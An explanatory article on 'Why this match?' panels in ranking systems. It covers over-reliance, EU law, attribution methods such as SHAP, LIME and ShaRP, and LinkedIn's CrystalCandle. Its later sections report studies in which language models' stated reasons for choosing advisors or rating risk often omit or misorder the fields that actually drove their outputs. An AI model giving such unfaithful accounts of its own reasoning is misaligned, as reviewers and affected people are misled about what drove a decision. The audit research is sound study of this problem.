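# "Why this match?" panels in ranking systems: do they improve judgement or only justify the ranking?

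## What the panel shows and what it would mean for it to help

A ranking system is software that scores items or people and lists them in order of score. Recruiters use these systems to sort applicants, sales teams to decide which accounts to call first, and savers to find a financial advisor. Social media feeds rank posts the same way. Many ranking systems also display an explanation panel, which gives reasons for an item's place, often under a heading like "Why this match?".

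Two questions about such a panel are easily confused, though a yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the ranking. The second is whether people who read them choose better than people who see only the list, especially when the ranking is wrong.

### A recruiter and five candidates

Suppose a logistics company wants a payroll manager. The advertisement asks for five years of payroll work, a professional certificate and some experience leading a team. A recruiter opens the ranking system and sees five applicants, but she has time to interview only two.

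| Rank | Candidate | Match score | Contributing factors | Sentence in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | 92 | + eight years in payroll; + certificate; + same industry | "Long payroll experience makes Adams a strong fit." |
| 2 | Brandt | 88 | + leads a team; + certificate; − three years in payroll | "Brandt combines a certificate with team leadership." |
| 3 | Costa | 87 | + seven years in payroll; + leads a team; − other industry | "Costa has led payroll teams, though in another industry." |
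| 4 | Dhillon | 79 | + certificate; + CV wording close to the advertisement; − no team | "Dhillon meets the formal requirements." |
| 5 | Evans | 71 | + same industry; − two years in payroll; − no certificate | "Evans knows the industry but is early in payroll." |

The contributing factors are the inputs that the panel lists as having raised or lowered a candidate's score. Designers often compute them with a feature attribution method, such as SHAP or LIME, which divides a model's score among its inputs. But a language model may write the panel's sentence from the CV and the advertisement, without access to the calculation that produced the 92.

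The 92 looks like a percentage, and the recruiter may well read it as one. But a match score only rates how well an item fits, and it need not be a probability. A confidence figure is presented as the chance that the system's output is right, so in principle someone can check it against how often the system is right. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) separate qualification (evidence that a person meets the job's criteria) from preference (whether the candidate or the employer is willing), and both from predictions of who will reply to a message. They argue that putting all of these under one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. Part of Adams's lead over Costa could come from a habit of answering recruiters quickly, and the recruiter couldn't tell that from the score.

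### What different readers want

The recruiter first wants the panel to help her decide whom to interview. When the hiring manager asks a day later why Costa got no interview, the recruiter wants it to help her defend that decision. If the company shares the panel with applicants, Costa would want grounds to contest the decision. A benefits caseworker reviewing claims ranked by predicted risk of error needs to check whether a flag is justified before acting on it. Sales staff want a reason to call one account before another, and preferably something to say on the call. Someone scrolling through a feed may only want to know why a post keeps appearing and how to see fewer like it.

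*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts the recipients of explanations into four groups: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who review the system afterwards. The report treats explanation as a means to human control and human rights, with no value of its own, and concludes that developers should measure an explanation by the purpose it serves for the person who receives it.

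These purposes require different information. To defend her decision, the recruiter needs a reason that the hiring manager will accept, and it hardly matters to her whether that reason affected the score. To appeal, Costa needs the reason that did affect it. If the system marked Costa down for a long commute but the panel lists industry, Costa will spend the appeal arguing about the wrong thing. To make the original decision, the recruiter needs a sign of whether the ranking is right in this particular case.

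### Faithful, plausible and helpful

A faithful explanation names the factors that changed the model's output. If a faithful panel lists Adams's certificate as a plus, deleting the certificate and rescoring the CV should lower the score of 92. A plausible explanation is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A rationalisation is a plausible explanation that supports an output without reporting what produced it. Experimenters use placebo explanations, which are panels with random or empty reasons, to measure how much of a panel's effect comes merely from looking like an explanation.

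Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a recruiter who distrusts the system may still follow it when short of time. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. A panel that raises trust in every case therefore does not necessarily help recruiters make better decisions.

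All of these definitions require a standard from outside the system for what counts as right. In a laboratory task the experimenter knows the answer, but in hiring nobody knows it for months, if ever, and company records are a poor substitute. Zhao and Wei point out that data on whom recruiters clicked or contacted don't separate who was visible, who was appealing and who was qualified.

The cases where the ranking is wrong need separate attention, as a worked example shows. Suppose that in eighty of a hundred lists like the one above, the top two are the right two. Without a panel, the recruiter follows the ranking 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and whenever she overrides a wrong one she finds the right pair. She ends up with the right pair 62 times: 56 by following good rankings and 6 by correcting bad ones. If a panel makes every ranking more persuasive, so that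 she follows it 90 per cent of the time, her total rises to 74 because she defers more often to a ranking that is usually right. But she now corrects only 2 of the 20 bad rankings, and she would have scored 80 by accepting every list unread. For her to add something of her own, the panel would have to widen the gap between how often she follows good rankings and how often she follows bad ones.

Since truth and usefulness are separate, a panel can have both, either or neither.

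Designers hope for a panel that is both faithful and helpful. Suppose Adams has four years of payroll experience, but the software counted eight because it added together two part-time posts held at the same time. The panel lists "eight years in payroll" as the main plus, which is what moved the score. The recruiter opens the CV, sees the overlapping dates and moves Adams down.

A panel can also be faithful but unhelpful. Suppose the years are correct, but the strongest fact about any of the five candidates is in Costa's cover letter, which describes running payroll on the software the company is about to install. The score doesn't take cover letters into account, so the recruiter reads five accurate panels, finds nothing that points to the mistake, and interviews Adams and Brandt instead of Costa.

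An explanation can misrepresent how a score was produced and still help the recruiter. Suppose Adams's score of 92 comes almost entirely from words that the CV shares with the advertisement, and the explanation is written by a language model that has no information about the scoring. The model writes that Adams's payroll posts overlap in time. This is false as an explanation because the overlap played no part in the score, but it is useful information about the candidate and leads the recruiter to make a better choice.

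In the remaining case, the panel is both unfaithful and unhelpful, which makes it a true rationalisation. Brandt ranks second because recruiters often opened profiles from Brandt's current employer, but the panel lists the certificate and the team as the reasons. Both are respectable reasons and appear on the CV, so the recruiter checks them, finds them correct and feels she has done her job.

Of the four cases, the faithful panel that does not help needs the most attention, because it would pass a purely technical audit. Omission is only one cause. Knowing that "same industry" raised a score does not tell the recruiter whether it *should* have, and she can't act on the information unless she already has a view on that. She may also lack the means or the time to check a factor. And her real choice is between Brandt and Costa, who are one point apart, so she needs a contrastive explanation,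 an answer to "why this candidate above that one?" The panel instead answers "why this candidate?" separately for each of the five. In each of these situations, the panel looks much the same whether the ranking is right or wrong, so a reader cannot use it to tell which.

### The case for panels and the case against

The argument for the panel is that a recruiter knows things the system does not: what the team is like, which certificates are worth having, that a certain employer inflates its job titles. She can check a stated reason against that knowledge, which she can't do with a bare score. If the reason is false or irrelevant, she can discount it, and over many lists she can learn what sort of mistake the system tends to make. *Explainable person–job recommendations* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 85 studies, gives three reasons for wanting explanations in recruitment software: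 users trust and accept the results more readily, developers find defects in the algorithm, and bias becomes easier to identify and correct. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its output, so it can be hard to judge whether a hiring decision treated someone unfairly. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without reasons people cannot challenge a wrong decision at all.

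Opponents can accept all of this and still argue that reasons make bad rankings persuasive as well as good ones. A top candidate's panel mostly lists points in that candidate's favour. A busy reader who sees three sensible-looking factors may take them as a sign that someone has checked, and read the CV less closely than she would have with a bare list. CERRE warns that explanations can make users complacent or worsen their cognitive biases, and that simplifying an explanation enough for people to understand it means leaving things out, some of which may matter.

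The usual measures do not show whether panels improve judgement or only justify the ranking. Tang and colleagues framed their review around transparency, fairness and user trust, and CERRE's measures of a meaningful explanation include satisfaction, trust and understanding. A persuasive placebo explanation could do well on satisfaction and trust. Readers' behaviour would better distinguish the two accounts. If panels expose errors, readers who see a panel should override bad rankings more often, but not good ones. If panels mainly persuade, readers should follow both good and bad rankings more often, and a placebo should have much the same effect. Both accounts could also be true, for different panels or different readers.

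### What the law requires in December 2026

Several European Union laws require explanations, each for a different reader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "solely" seems to exclude the recruiter's list, since she makes the choice herself. But in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the firm that receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a match score from an outside vendor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, the court held that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied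 to their data, which comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful.

The Digital Services Act also already applies, and it requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. In CERRE's terms, this is a "global" explanation, which describes the system as a whole, while a "Why this match?" panel is a "local" explanation, which describes a single output. A platform can meet this duty without telling users why a particular post appeared.

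The AI Act is the law most directly concerned with software like the recruiter's. The Commission's AI Act page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, put tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates in the same category. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system may be high-risk even when a human makes the final choice, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

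Most of the duties that follow from this label are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the core requirements for systems of this type from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. According to the updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists general transparency rules as starting in August 2026, and new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material as starting that December. Neither requires anyone to explain a ranking. Employers must already support the AI literacy of staff who use such systems, though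 the Omnibus removed any suggestion that they must guarantee a particular level.

Article 86, reprinted on RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* page, gives people a right to an explanation when a company or authority bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. The Act applies to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. If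 Costa invoked Article 86 today, the company would have a good argument that it owes no explanation yet. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc expresses doubt that the article will change much in practice even once it takes full effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the equivalent GDPR right.

All of these rights belong to the person the system ranked. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are the provisions relevant to the recruiter. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. Article 14 is the only duty here that concerns what readers do with an explanation, and it too does not apply until December 2027.

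## How the stated factors are computed, and why they may not explain the order

Each plus and minus in the recruiter's panels is, or appears to be, calculated. Designers can use several methods, and their choice can change which factors she sees. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain a single number, such as one applicant's credit score, which is different from explaining the order of the recruiter's list.

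### Shapley values

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In a ranking system, SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

Suppose a score gives 4 points for a certificate, 2 for having led a team, and 12 for both together. If the certificate comes first, it adds 4 and leadership then adds 8. If leadership comes first, it adds 2 and the certificate adds 10. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so the certificate gets 7 and leadership gets 5. For *n* inputs the rule is:

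$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to the output when it joins that group. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

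Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps with a baseline. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of doing this: copy the missing values together from other real candidates, draw each value separately, or take them all from one reference candidate. The baseline can determine whether a factor appears as a plus or a minus. If each year of payroll work is worth 2 points, an applicant with six years gets +6 against an average applicant with three years, and −4 against an average shortlisted candidate with eight. Her score is the same in both cases, and both figures are correct. The paper's main example is a ranking of 189 American computer science departments, of which more than 70 per cent score below the mean. Many departments, even some in the top half of the list, show mostly minuses when measured against that mean.

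Shapley values guarantee that the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the candidate's score and the baseline score, that an input that never changes $v$ gets zero, and that two inputs with identical effects get equal credit. They are the only division that meets these conditions and one more, on how contributions behave when two scores are added together. But these guarantees apply to $v$, and $v$ depends on the baseline. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) describes a long dispute over how to set that baseline. Some researchers draw the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. Others object that this ignores correlations between inputs and can pair a 22-year-old with twenty years of experience, so they draw only values that fit the known inputs. With their method, however, an input that the model never uses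 can get credit for predicting one that it does use.

Exact calculation is also slow, because the number of groups doubles with every added input. For a dataset of about 3,500 people with ten inputs each, it took Pliatsika and colleagues over half an hour to calculate the result for each person in the data. Sampling cut this to under ten seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, so the numbers behind a live panel will often be estimates.

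### Local linear models and attention weights

LIME is based on the idea that even a complicated model may be roughly linear across small changes to its input. The software makes many altered copies of a CV, has the model score each one, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that equation become the contributing factors. They don't have to add up to the score. Because the equation is fitted to those particular copies, altering the CV differently or measuring closeness differently can produce a different list.

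Only certain models have attention weights, chiefly those that process text. When such a model processes a word in a CV, it gives every word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information from the words in those proportions. A designer can highlight the words with the highest weights with almost no extra computation. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these weights are part of the model's own calculation, but they don't measure how much each word contributed to the score. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show that a word lowered the score, and later steps may discard the information from a heavily weighted word. A large model also computes many sets of weights for the same text, and someone has to choose which set to display.

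### Counterfactual changes and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, preferably a small one, that would have changed the result: "With two years in the same industry, Costa would have ranked second." Anyone with access to the system can test this by editing the CV and rerunning the ranking. The test can't show how much each factor contributed, or whether this was the only change that would have worked. The change may also be impossible to make.

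The easiest method is to ask a language model for the reasons, but these are only guesses if other software computed the score. Even if the model did the ranking itself, its explanation is a separate piece of text, and researchers have measured how often such text leaves out what led to the answer.

In *JobMatchAI*, Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) describe a job-search system that computes a match score as a transparent weighted sum of six factors: skills (35 per cent), experience (25), location (15), salary (10), similarity of wording (10) and company fit (5). A language model then writes a paragraph from the six finished scores and the evidence for them from a skills database, so it can't raise a score. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of these paragraphs and found no unsupported claims, but only 67 mentioned the factor that had contributed most. The share was 94 per cent for strong matches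 but below 60 for medium and weak ones, mainly because those paragraphs focused on what didn't fit. The keyword check may have missed some indirect mentions.

JobMatchAI's arithmetic is completely open. Experience can add at most 25 points out of 100, so any job with a skills fit above about 72 per cent has skills as its largest contribution, whether it ranks first or fortieth. Better wording of the explanation would not fix this limitation.

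### Why A ranks above B

Take two candidates for another vacancy, A and B, with contributions measured against an average candidate.

| | Skills | Experience | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +6 | +2 | 28 |
| B | +20 | +1 | +5 | 26 |
| A minus B | 0 | +5 | −3 | +2 |

Both panels correctly list skills first, because skills are the main reason A and B each score above average. But the two candidates don't differ on skills, so skills explain none of A's lead over B. A leads by 2 points, gaining 5 from experience and losing 3 on location. The recruiter therefore has to decide whether A's extra experience outweighs B's better location, but the panels draw her attention to skills. If the job is remote, location shouldn't count and A's lead should be 5 points. If A gained the extra experience on software that the company has abandoned, B may be the better choice.

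This is likely to happen near the top of many lists. Candidates rank there because they have the strengths that add most to the score, so they tend to share those strengths, and smaller factors determine their order.

For a system that scores each candidate separately, the bottom row of the table is a proper contrastive explanation. Shapley values are additive, so if both candidates have the same baseline, a designer who already has their SHAP values can find each factor's contribution to the difference between their scores by subtracting one candidate's value for that factor from the other's.

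Subtraction doesn't work when the model has no separate score for each item. Some models compare candidates in pairs, and Hu and colleagues point out that such preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of individual scores can reproduce that pattern. Their method, Pref-SHAP, explains the pairwise model directly. It removes the same input from both items at once, so swapping the two items only reverses the signs of the contributions. If a designer instead joins the two records and runs ordinary SHAP on the result, every input gets two contributions, and the explanation can depend on which candidate came first in the joined record.

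Knowing the scoring formula doesn't show which factor determines the order either. Pliatsika and colleagues give an example with eight college applicants, scored as 0.4 × school grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay. The essay has the smallest weight, but it alone determines the order of the top six applicants' scores, because each of them gets 3.6 points from grades and test result combined. Ranking all eight by essay alone produces the same top four in the same order.

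A change in score may also leave the order unchanged. When Dia, one of the applicants in the example, improves her essay from 4 to 5, her score rises from 4.4 to 4.6, but she stays in third place. A feature attribution method would correctly show the extra points, even though they didn't change her position.

### Methods made for rankings

ShaRP keeps Shapley's formula but changes what $v$ measures. To explain a candidate's rank, it replaces some of the candidate's inputs with other candidates' values, puts the altered candidate back in the list, and records the new position. It can also record whether the candidate makes the shortlist. The results can differ considerably from an explanation of the score, so advice on improving a rank can differ from advice on improving a score. In the ranking of computer science departments, which counts publications in four areas, Texas A&M is 34th. Interdisciplinary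 research contributes most to its score, followed by AI and then systems, while theory counts against it. For its rank, systems contributes most, with a gain of about 21 places from the middle of the list, and theory helps slightly.

To compare two items, ShaRP uses one as the baseline for the other. Georgia Tech ranks fifth and Stanford sixth, though Stanford has the higher figure in every area except systems. In the pairwise explanation, Georgia Tech's systems figure raises it by five places, but its lower figures in the other areas almost cancel that gain.

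A method can pass the usual technical check while explaining the wrong thing. Pliatsika and colleagues measured fidelity, meaning how closely the contributions add up to the output they are supposed to explain. When explaining scores, LIME's fidelity averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 across their datasets and SHAP's between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Yet SHAP gave nearly identical explanations for departments with similar inputs even when their ranks were far apart. In a user study, seven people given rank explanations answered 73 per cent of questions about the ranking correctly, against 67 per cent for six people given score explanations. The study was too small to settle whether the difference is real.

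Other methods explain a whole list at once, usually a page of search results. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) fits LIME's linear model to reproduce the order of the documents. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses Shapley's formula with $v$ as a standard measure of how near the top the relevant documents are. It removes a word from the query and all the documents, ranks the documents again, and records how far the measure falls.

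To test the methods, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild each list from the seven strongest words alone, which is close to what a panel would show. They scored the match from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). For ten documents ranked by one neural search model, RankSHAP scored 0.59, Rank-LIME 0.41 and random attributions 0.12. For a hundred documents, RankSHAP's score fell to 0.39. Even the best method in the comparison recovered the order only loosely from seven words. These methods also explain the list as a whole, so none of them could show why Costa came third.

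### Which films put *Alien* above *Braveheart*?

Recommender systems for films or music often rank items by what a user liked before, so the possible reasons for a ranking are entries in the user's history. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, look for the entries whose removal would make two recommended items swap places. In their example, a system ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user. When they delete *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history and run the system again, it ranks *Braveheart* above *Alien*.

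Trying every combination of films would take too long, so the method trains a second neural network to find good candidates for removal. The network gives each film in the history a number between 0 and 1 for how much it supports *Alien*, and another for how much it supports *Braveheart*. The method multiplies the support for *Alien* by one minus the support for *Braveheart*, so the highest scores go to films that support *Alien* but not *Braveheart*. Training rewards the network for separating the two using as few films from the history as possible, while the recommender stays fixed. The method then deletes the highest-scoring films, a tenth of the history at a time, until the order flips.

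Varasteh and colleagues tested this on film, music and Pinterest data with two types of recommender. Their best version reversed 77 to 92 per cent of pairs by removing 7 to 24 items on average. It beat every alternative in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it reversed 78 per cent of pairs, while an older method, ACCENT, reversed 86 per cent with fewer deletions.

For every successful explanation of this kind, the software has rerun the ranking and confirmed that the two items swap. It is less clear whether anyone could use these explanations, which the researchers have not yet tested on users. On the film data, the average explanation would have to list more than twenty titles, and the averages leave out pairs that never swapped. A shorter list may sometimes exist, since the software only removes items in the order the network gives. Many explanations also depend on very popular items.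 When the researchers barred the most popular 15 per cent of items, the share of pairs they could swap in the music data fell from over 80 per cent to about a quarter.

### When valid methods name different factors

Shapley values and LIME can both be applied correctly to the same score and still produce different panels. Suppose a score gives 2 points for each year of payroll work, up to 10 points, plus 3 points for a certificate. An applicant has eight years and the certificate, while the average applicant has two years and no certificate. Her Shapley values are +6 for experience and +3 for the certificate. If LIME uses copies of her CV with between six and ten years of experience, it gives experience no weight, because five years already earns the maximum. Its panel would list only the certificate. The Shapley values describe how she differs from the average applicant, and LIME describes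 what would happen if her CV were slightly different. A recruiter who sees "main factor: certificate" cannot tell which of these the panel shows.

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees counted explanations as conflicting if they differed in the top factors, the order of the factors, or whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME produces coefficients and SHAP produces shares of the output.

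Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a model that predicted reoffending from only seven facts about each defendant, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that classified news stories, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. Images were a partial exception, since LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95 per cent of their top regions. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 per cent of the answers either gave a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

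Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain accurately, so different methods go wrong in different ways. Some of their results are also consistent with the methods measuring different things, as in the payroll example, rather than making errors. Four of the methods they compared use a model's gradients (its sensitivity to small changes in each input). Two of these measure sensitivity alone, and two combine it with the input's actual value. The methods agreed closely within each pair and mostly disagreed across the pairs. Both explanations are probably true of some models, but they are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody has a correct list of factors to compare against.

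Later work has found the same problem in rankings. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan report that Rank-LIME and an earlier adaptation of LIME give contradictory explanations when a designer changes their settings. They also cite a study of search engines in which attributions for the same query had little correlation when the baseline document changed. They propose requiring any method to satisfy Shapley's conditions, adapted to ranked lists, and prove that only RankSHAP's formula does. However, the proof assumes that a baseline and a measure of a good list have already been chosen, and much of the disagreement is about those choices.

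### From contributions to sentences at LinkedIn

Few recruiters or sales staff see raw attributions. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes how LinkedIn turns them into sentences for its sales staff. One of the company's models uses more than a hundred inputs to predict which customers will buy more job advertisements when they renew. SHAP or LIME gives each input an importance score, producing a list of entries like "job_view_s4: 0.013". The CrystalCandle system converts this list into text in several steps.

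First, people who know the model sort its inputs into groups. Views per job two months ago and views per job last month are grouped as "views per job". That group and "viewers per job" go into a wider group, "job view", because a salesperson learns much the same thing from both. The software then fills in a template for each smaller group, producing a sentence such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."

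The software then ranks the sentences, giving each one the highest importance score of any input in its group. In Yang and colleagues' example, the sentence about views gets 0.6, the one about job slots already bought gets 0.4, and the one about viewers gets 0.3. To remove duplicates, the software keeps only the highest-scoring sentence from each wider group. It therefore drops the sentence about viewers, and the salesperson reads about views and then job slots.

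Each step makes the text easier to read and moves it further from the calculation:

- **Grouping can change the order.** Because a sentence takes the highest score in its group and not the total, three related inputs worth 0.3 each rank below a single input worth 0.4.
- **The template can change the meaning.** The attribution gives separate credit to the number of views in each month, but the sentence is about growth between them. A model that responds only to the latest level would produce the same sentence, and the salesperson would conclude that growth had driven the prediction.
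- **Thresholds hide reasons.** In LinkedIn's example settings, the views sentence appears only if views rose by more than 10 per cent, however much they mattered to the model.
- **Weights demote reasons.** Designers can multiply an input's importance by a number between 0 and 1 if they think it predicts well but tells sales staff little. With a weight of 0.5, the strongest factor in the example would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, behind job slots.
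- **Outside facts can enter.** A sentence may include details that the model never received, such as the website a customer visited most, as long as it also contains at least one real input.

Yang and colleagues say the selection is meant to present the sentences that "show the strongest signals to support the model recommendations". This suits a salesperson preparing for a call, but is less useful to one checking whether the recommendation is wrong, because evidence against it is unlikely to appear.

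LinkedIn later built CrystalCandle into Account Prioritizer, which ranks each salesperson's existing customers by how much their spending is likely to grow or shrink. In *Unlocking Sales Growth*, Jena, Yang and Tan (2023) mention an optional reweighting that moves "actionable" sentences up the list, so a reason can appear higher because a salesperson can act on it. They also adjust each prediction for the customer's existing level of spending before ranking, so that large and small accounts are comparable. This adjustment can change the order of accounts, but the panel will leave it out if the attributions describe the prediction before the adjustment.

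## Audits of whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor can test a stated reason without seeing inside the software. If the panel cites Adams's certificate, for example, the auditor can delete it from the CV and see whether the score changes. The test doesn't need recruiters, because it only compares the panel with the system's behaviour. It also works on reasons written by a language model.

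### Thirteen advisors and three reasons

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, audited the reasons language models gave for their choices at the American bank BNY. They gave the models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 fields such as age, income, financial goals and preferred way of communicating. For each client, the model chose one of 13 invented advisors and named, in order, the three fields that had most influenced its choice. The instructions made clear what counted as influential by telling the model to consider whether a different value in a field would change the outcome, and whether that field alone would determine it.

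The researchers then measured each field's influence in two ways. To measure necessity, they changed one field to the most different value available, so that the youngest age bracket became the oldest and a yes became a no. They left the other 17 fields alone, ran the altered profile three times and recorded how often the model chose a different advisor:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^-}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^-} \mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\bigr]$$

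To measure sufficiency, they kept one field, marked the other 17 as unknown and recorded how often the model still chose the original advisor:

$$PS(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^+}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^+} \mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\bigr]$$

$y$ is the advisor the model chose for the original profile, and $M$ gives the model's choice for an altered profile. The profile $x_{-f}$ has only field $f$ changed, and $x_{+f}$ has only field $f$ kept. The index $t$ numbers the runs, $n_f^-$ and $n_f^+$ are the numbers of valid answers, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

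Suppose a model matches a 30-year-old client with an advisor who specialises in young professionals. If the client's age is changed to the oldest bracket, the model picks a different advisor in two of three runs, so age has a necessity score of 2/3. If the model is given only the client's age, it picks the original advisor in one of three runs, so age has a sufficiency score of 1/3. These scores mean that age affects this match but is usually not enough to produce it.

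Pawar and colleagues compared the order in which a model named its three fields with the order of the fields' measured scores, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed), with unrelated orders near 0. The average was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency. With three items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.5, so the stated order was usually better than a random one, but not by much.

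A missing reason probably matters more to someone reading a panel than a wrong order. In 57.6 per cent of answers, at least one field the model hadn't named scored higher for necessity than the weakest field it had named. For sufficiency, the share was 58.1 per cent. The field named first usually belonged there, with an average necessity score of 0.731, compared with 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third. But the strongest unnamed field averaged 0.698, so a typical panel built from these answers would omit a field nearly as important as its main reason.

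That comparison is a strict test of the models because it sets the best of fifteen unnamed fields against the worst of three named ones. Each score comes from at most three runs, so a single odd answer can shift it by a third, and some of the apparent omissions will be due to chance. The three named fields averaged 0.584 for necessity, and the three strongest of the other fifteen averaged 0.561. The models clearly did not pick fields at random, but they often missed at least one of the top three.

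The models' explanations were much more accurate about what mattered in general than about individual profiles. Across all the profiles, the fields named most often in the explanations also had the highest average scores, with correlations of 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. Someone who read hundreds of these panels could form a fair idea of what usually drives a match, but would still often be wrong about a particular client, which is the case a "Why this match?" panel is supposed to explain.

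In a second task, the models rated how risky a user's request to a chatbot was, from 1 to 5, and named the three types of risk that had most influenced the rating. The correlations were higher, at 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency, and omissions were rarer, at 25.8 and 8.9 per cent. Omissions probably fell largely because each request contained only three or four risks, which left little to omit. The models still named attempts to bypass the chatbot's safety rules more often than any other risk, though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings. A reviewer who relied on the stated reasons would therefore misjudge what drives the ratings.

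### Does more reasoning help?

Pawar and colleagues describe their results as covering eight models, but four of the eight are the same model, GPT-5.4, with different amounts of reasoning before it answers. Counting GPT-5.4 once would leave the necessity correlation for advisors at about 0.35 and lower the sufficiency correlation to about 0.30. The four settings do allow a comparison within a single model:

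| GPT-5.4 reasoning | Omissions by sufficiency, advisors | Omissions by sufficiency, risk ratings | Order and necessity, advisors | Order and sufficiency, advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

With more reasoning, the model less often left out fields that were stronger by the sufficiency measure. It also ordered the fields better, but most of that improvement came with the first step up from no reasoning, and after that the correlations rose and fell without a clear trend. At the highest reasoning setting, two in five answers about advisors still omitted a field with a higher sufficiency score than one of the three named.

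Choosing the right fields and ordering them correctly were also separate skills. When choosing advisors, Claude Opus 4.6 left out a stronger field less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (51 per cent of the time against 64 per cent for necessity, and 52 against 76 per cent for sufficiency). But Sonnet 5's order agreed much better with the measured scores. None of four more elaborate instructions, including one that made the model draft, criticise and revise its reasons, consistently improved the match with necessity scores.

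### What changing one field at a time can miss

A necessity score can be zero for a factor that decided the match. Suppose a model sends wealthy clients to one advisor, and the profile contains both net worth and investible assets. If only one field is changed, the other still shows that the client is wealthy, so the match stays the same and both fields appear irrelevant. The sufficiency test catches this case, because either field alone could produce the same match. But when a match depends on a combination, such as being young and owning a business, each field can fail the sufficiency test when tested alone.

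Marking 17 fields as unknown creates a different problem, because a model might choose the same general-purpose advisor whenever a client's profile is nearly empty. Every field would then look sufficient for clients the model had originally matched with that advisor.

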